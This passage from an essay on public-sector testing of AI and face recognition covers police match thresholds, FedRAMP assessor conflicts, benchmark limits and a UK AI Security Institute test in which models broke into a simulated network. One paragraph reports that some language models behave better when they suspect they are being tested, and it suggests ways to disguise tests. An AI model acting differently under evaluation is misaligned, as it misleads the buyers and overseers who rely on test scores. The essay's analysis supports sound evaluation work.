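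Police inspectors reviewed the checks in 2026 and found them uneven. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead and not evidence. In a few cases, officers relied on the results so heavily that they took inappropriate action. Some users also submitted blurred photos or photos with several faces.

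Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, though nobody knows how many people they questioned by mistake. A force could test its operators cheaply by adding candidates known to be wrong to routine searches and checking whether the operators accept more of them for some groups than for others.

### Assessors who work for the vendor

Governments can also leave testing to private companies that they have accredited. FedRAMP, the US programme that clears cloud services for federal use, relies on such companies to assess security. The assessors are supposed to be independent, but the companies they evaluate pay them. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) calls this a conflict of interest. An assessor that fails too many clients can expect to lose business to more lenient ones. Dudley also reports that the small government office meant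 to ensure the security of these services was an early target of the Department of Government Efficiency, so government oversight of the assessors may be weaker as well.

The arrangement is attractive because taxpayers don't pay for the assessments directly. Governments could keep that advantage by charging vendors a fee and assigning the assessors themselves. They could also repeat a few assessments chosen at random. If 100 assessments a year cost $200,000 each, redoing five would cost $1 million, and assessors would know that someone might check their work.

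Having the buyer pay the tester doesn't always solve the problem, because the buyer can also want a particular answer. The executives in charge of Canada's Phoenix pay system approved the questions for the review that found the system ready, while Gartner, working for a different department, gave an accurate warning. The editing of the Evolv report suggests that the tester should also control the published text.

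FedRAMP clearance covers the security of a cloud service, so it would give a benefits agency little evidence about whether an AI tool reads claims correctly.

### General tests of language models

GSA's tests of the models on USAi are closer to what agencies need, because GSA is itself a buyer and reruns them when vendors release new versions. Tests run on the Army's Project Linchpin could likewise serve every military programme that shares its infrastructure. But a general score may still be a poor predictor of how well a model will do a particular job.

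Suppose a set of 1,000 questions includes 50 on benefit rules. Model A answers 920 correctly and model B 900, so A looks better. But if A got only 35 of the 50 benefits questions right and B got 45, a benefits agency should prefer B. To see this, the agency needs the results for each question, or at least for each subject. It would be even better if agencies could add their own questions and have GSA run them on every model.

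The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests the most capable models, has more expertise and access than almost any buyer. The US has a comparable body within NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December 2026 the British institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

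Those conditions mostly suit the institute's purpose, which is to find out how much harm a model could do. A benefits agency wants to know other things, such as how often a product with its safeguards on misreads a doctor's letter. The institute's result won't help with that, and the institute seems very unlikely to test the document reader that a county wants to buy.

The setup error is more relevant to ordinary buyers. If specialists can give a model an unintended advantage, so can an agency running its first test. For example, an agency could easily leave an investigator's conclusion in the claim files it sends to the vendor, which would make the tool seem much better at detecting fraud than it is. The institute disclosed its error, so readers can allow for it. An agency should record how it set up each test and ask someone who did not design the test to check the files before it starts.

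Another difficulty is that some language models show signs of knowing they are being tested. OpenAI's own safety documentation reported more such signs in GPT-6.2 Astra. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its score will be too high. This probably matters little for reading letters, where the model has no obvious reason to work differently. It matters more for an AI agent that must follow rules while handling money or personal records.

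A buyer can make its test harder to recognise by using real past cases and sending them through the same channel as live work. It can also compare the test result with its monthly checks of live cases. If an agent broke a rule in 1% of test cases and 5% of live ones, the buyer should investigate, though the live cases may have been harder.

### Whether the expertise reaches the buyer

Police forces run the searches and make the arrests, but the Home Office bought the database software and ordered the test. A minister, Sarah Jones, told Parliament that the Home Office ordered it to let forces assure themselves that they were meeting their legal duty on equality (Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2025)). The result reached the police chiefs who set the threshold, and they acted on it within weeks but then changed their minds. The tester had no say in how they used the result, much as Gartner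 had none over Phoenix.

The new system may have the same weakness. The Home Office plans to recommend settings based on the laboratory's evidence and to monitor the results, but it says the police can consider changing the national settings as a matter of operational policy. If forces complain again about too few leads, the police could lower the threshold again.

The law that the government announced in November 2026 might prevent this. It would require independent tests for bias by age, gender and race, and create a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules. The watchdog should insist that police publish the threshold they use. In December 2025 the Home Office and the police chiefs refused to disclose it, so outsiders could not tell which row of the laboratory's table applied. The Home Office did say that the software found the right person more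 than 99% of the time at the setting police used. In the table, that rate suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the bias is large.

A local police force can act on its own doubts about a system. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex Police paused its live face recognition, which scans passers-by, after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias. A force that wants to do the same needs at least one person who can read a test report and has the authority to stop a deployment.

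Central bodies can do most for small buyers by collecting hard-to-get test data once and reusing it. The Metropolitan Police collected photos of volunteers in 2022 to test NEC's software, and the laboratory reused them to test Cognitec's. No single force could sensibly have recruited 401 people and gathered 180,000 custody photos to check one product.

The buyer may then have little left to do. Suppose a city wants face recognition to let employees into its offices. It could use NIST's reports to choose two or three algorithms, make sure the vendor is selling the version NIST tested, and photograph 100 willing employees with the cameras it intends to install. If the software recognised all 100, the true failure rate could still be about 3%, which the city may find acceptable if there is a receptionist. The city can also compare the photos with each other, which gives 4,950 pairs of different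 people, and look for false matches at the threshold it plans to use.
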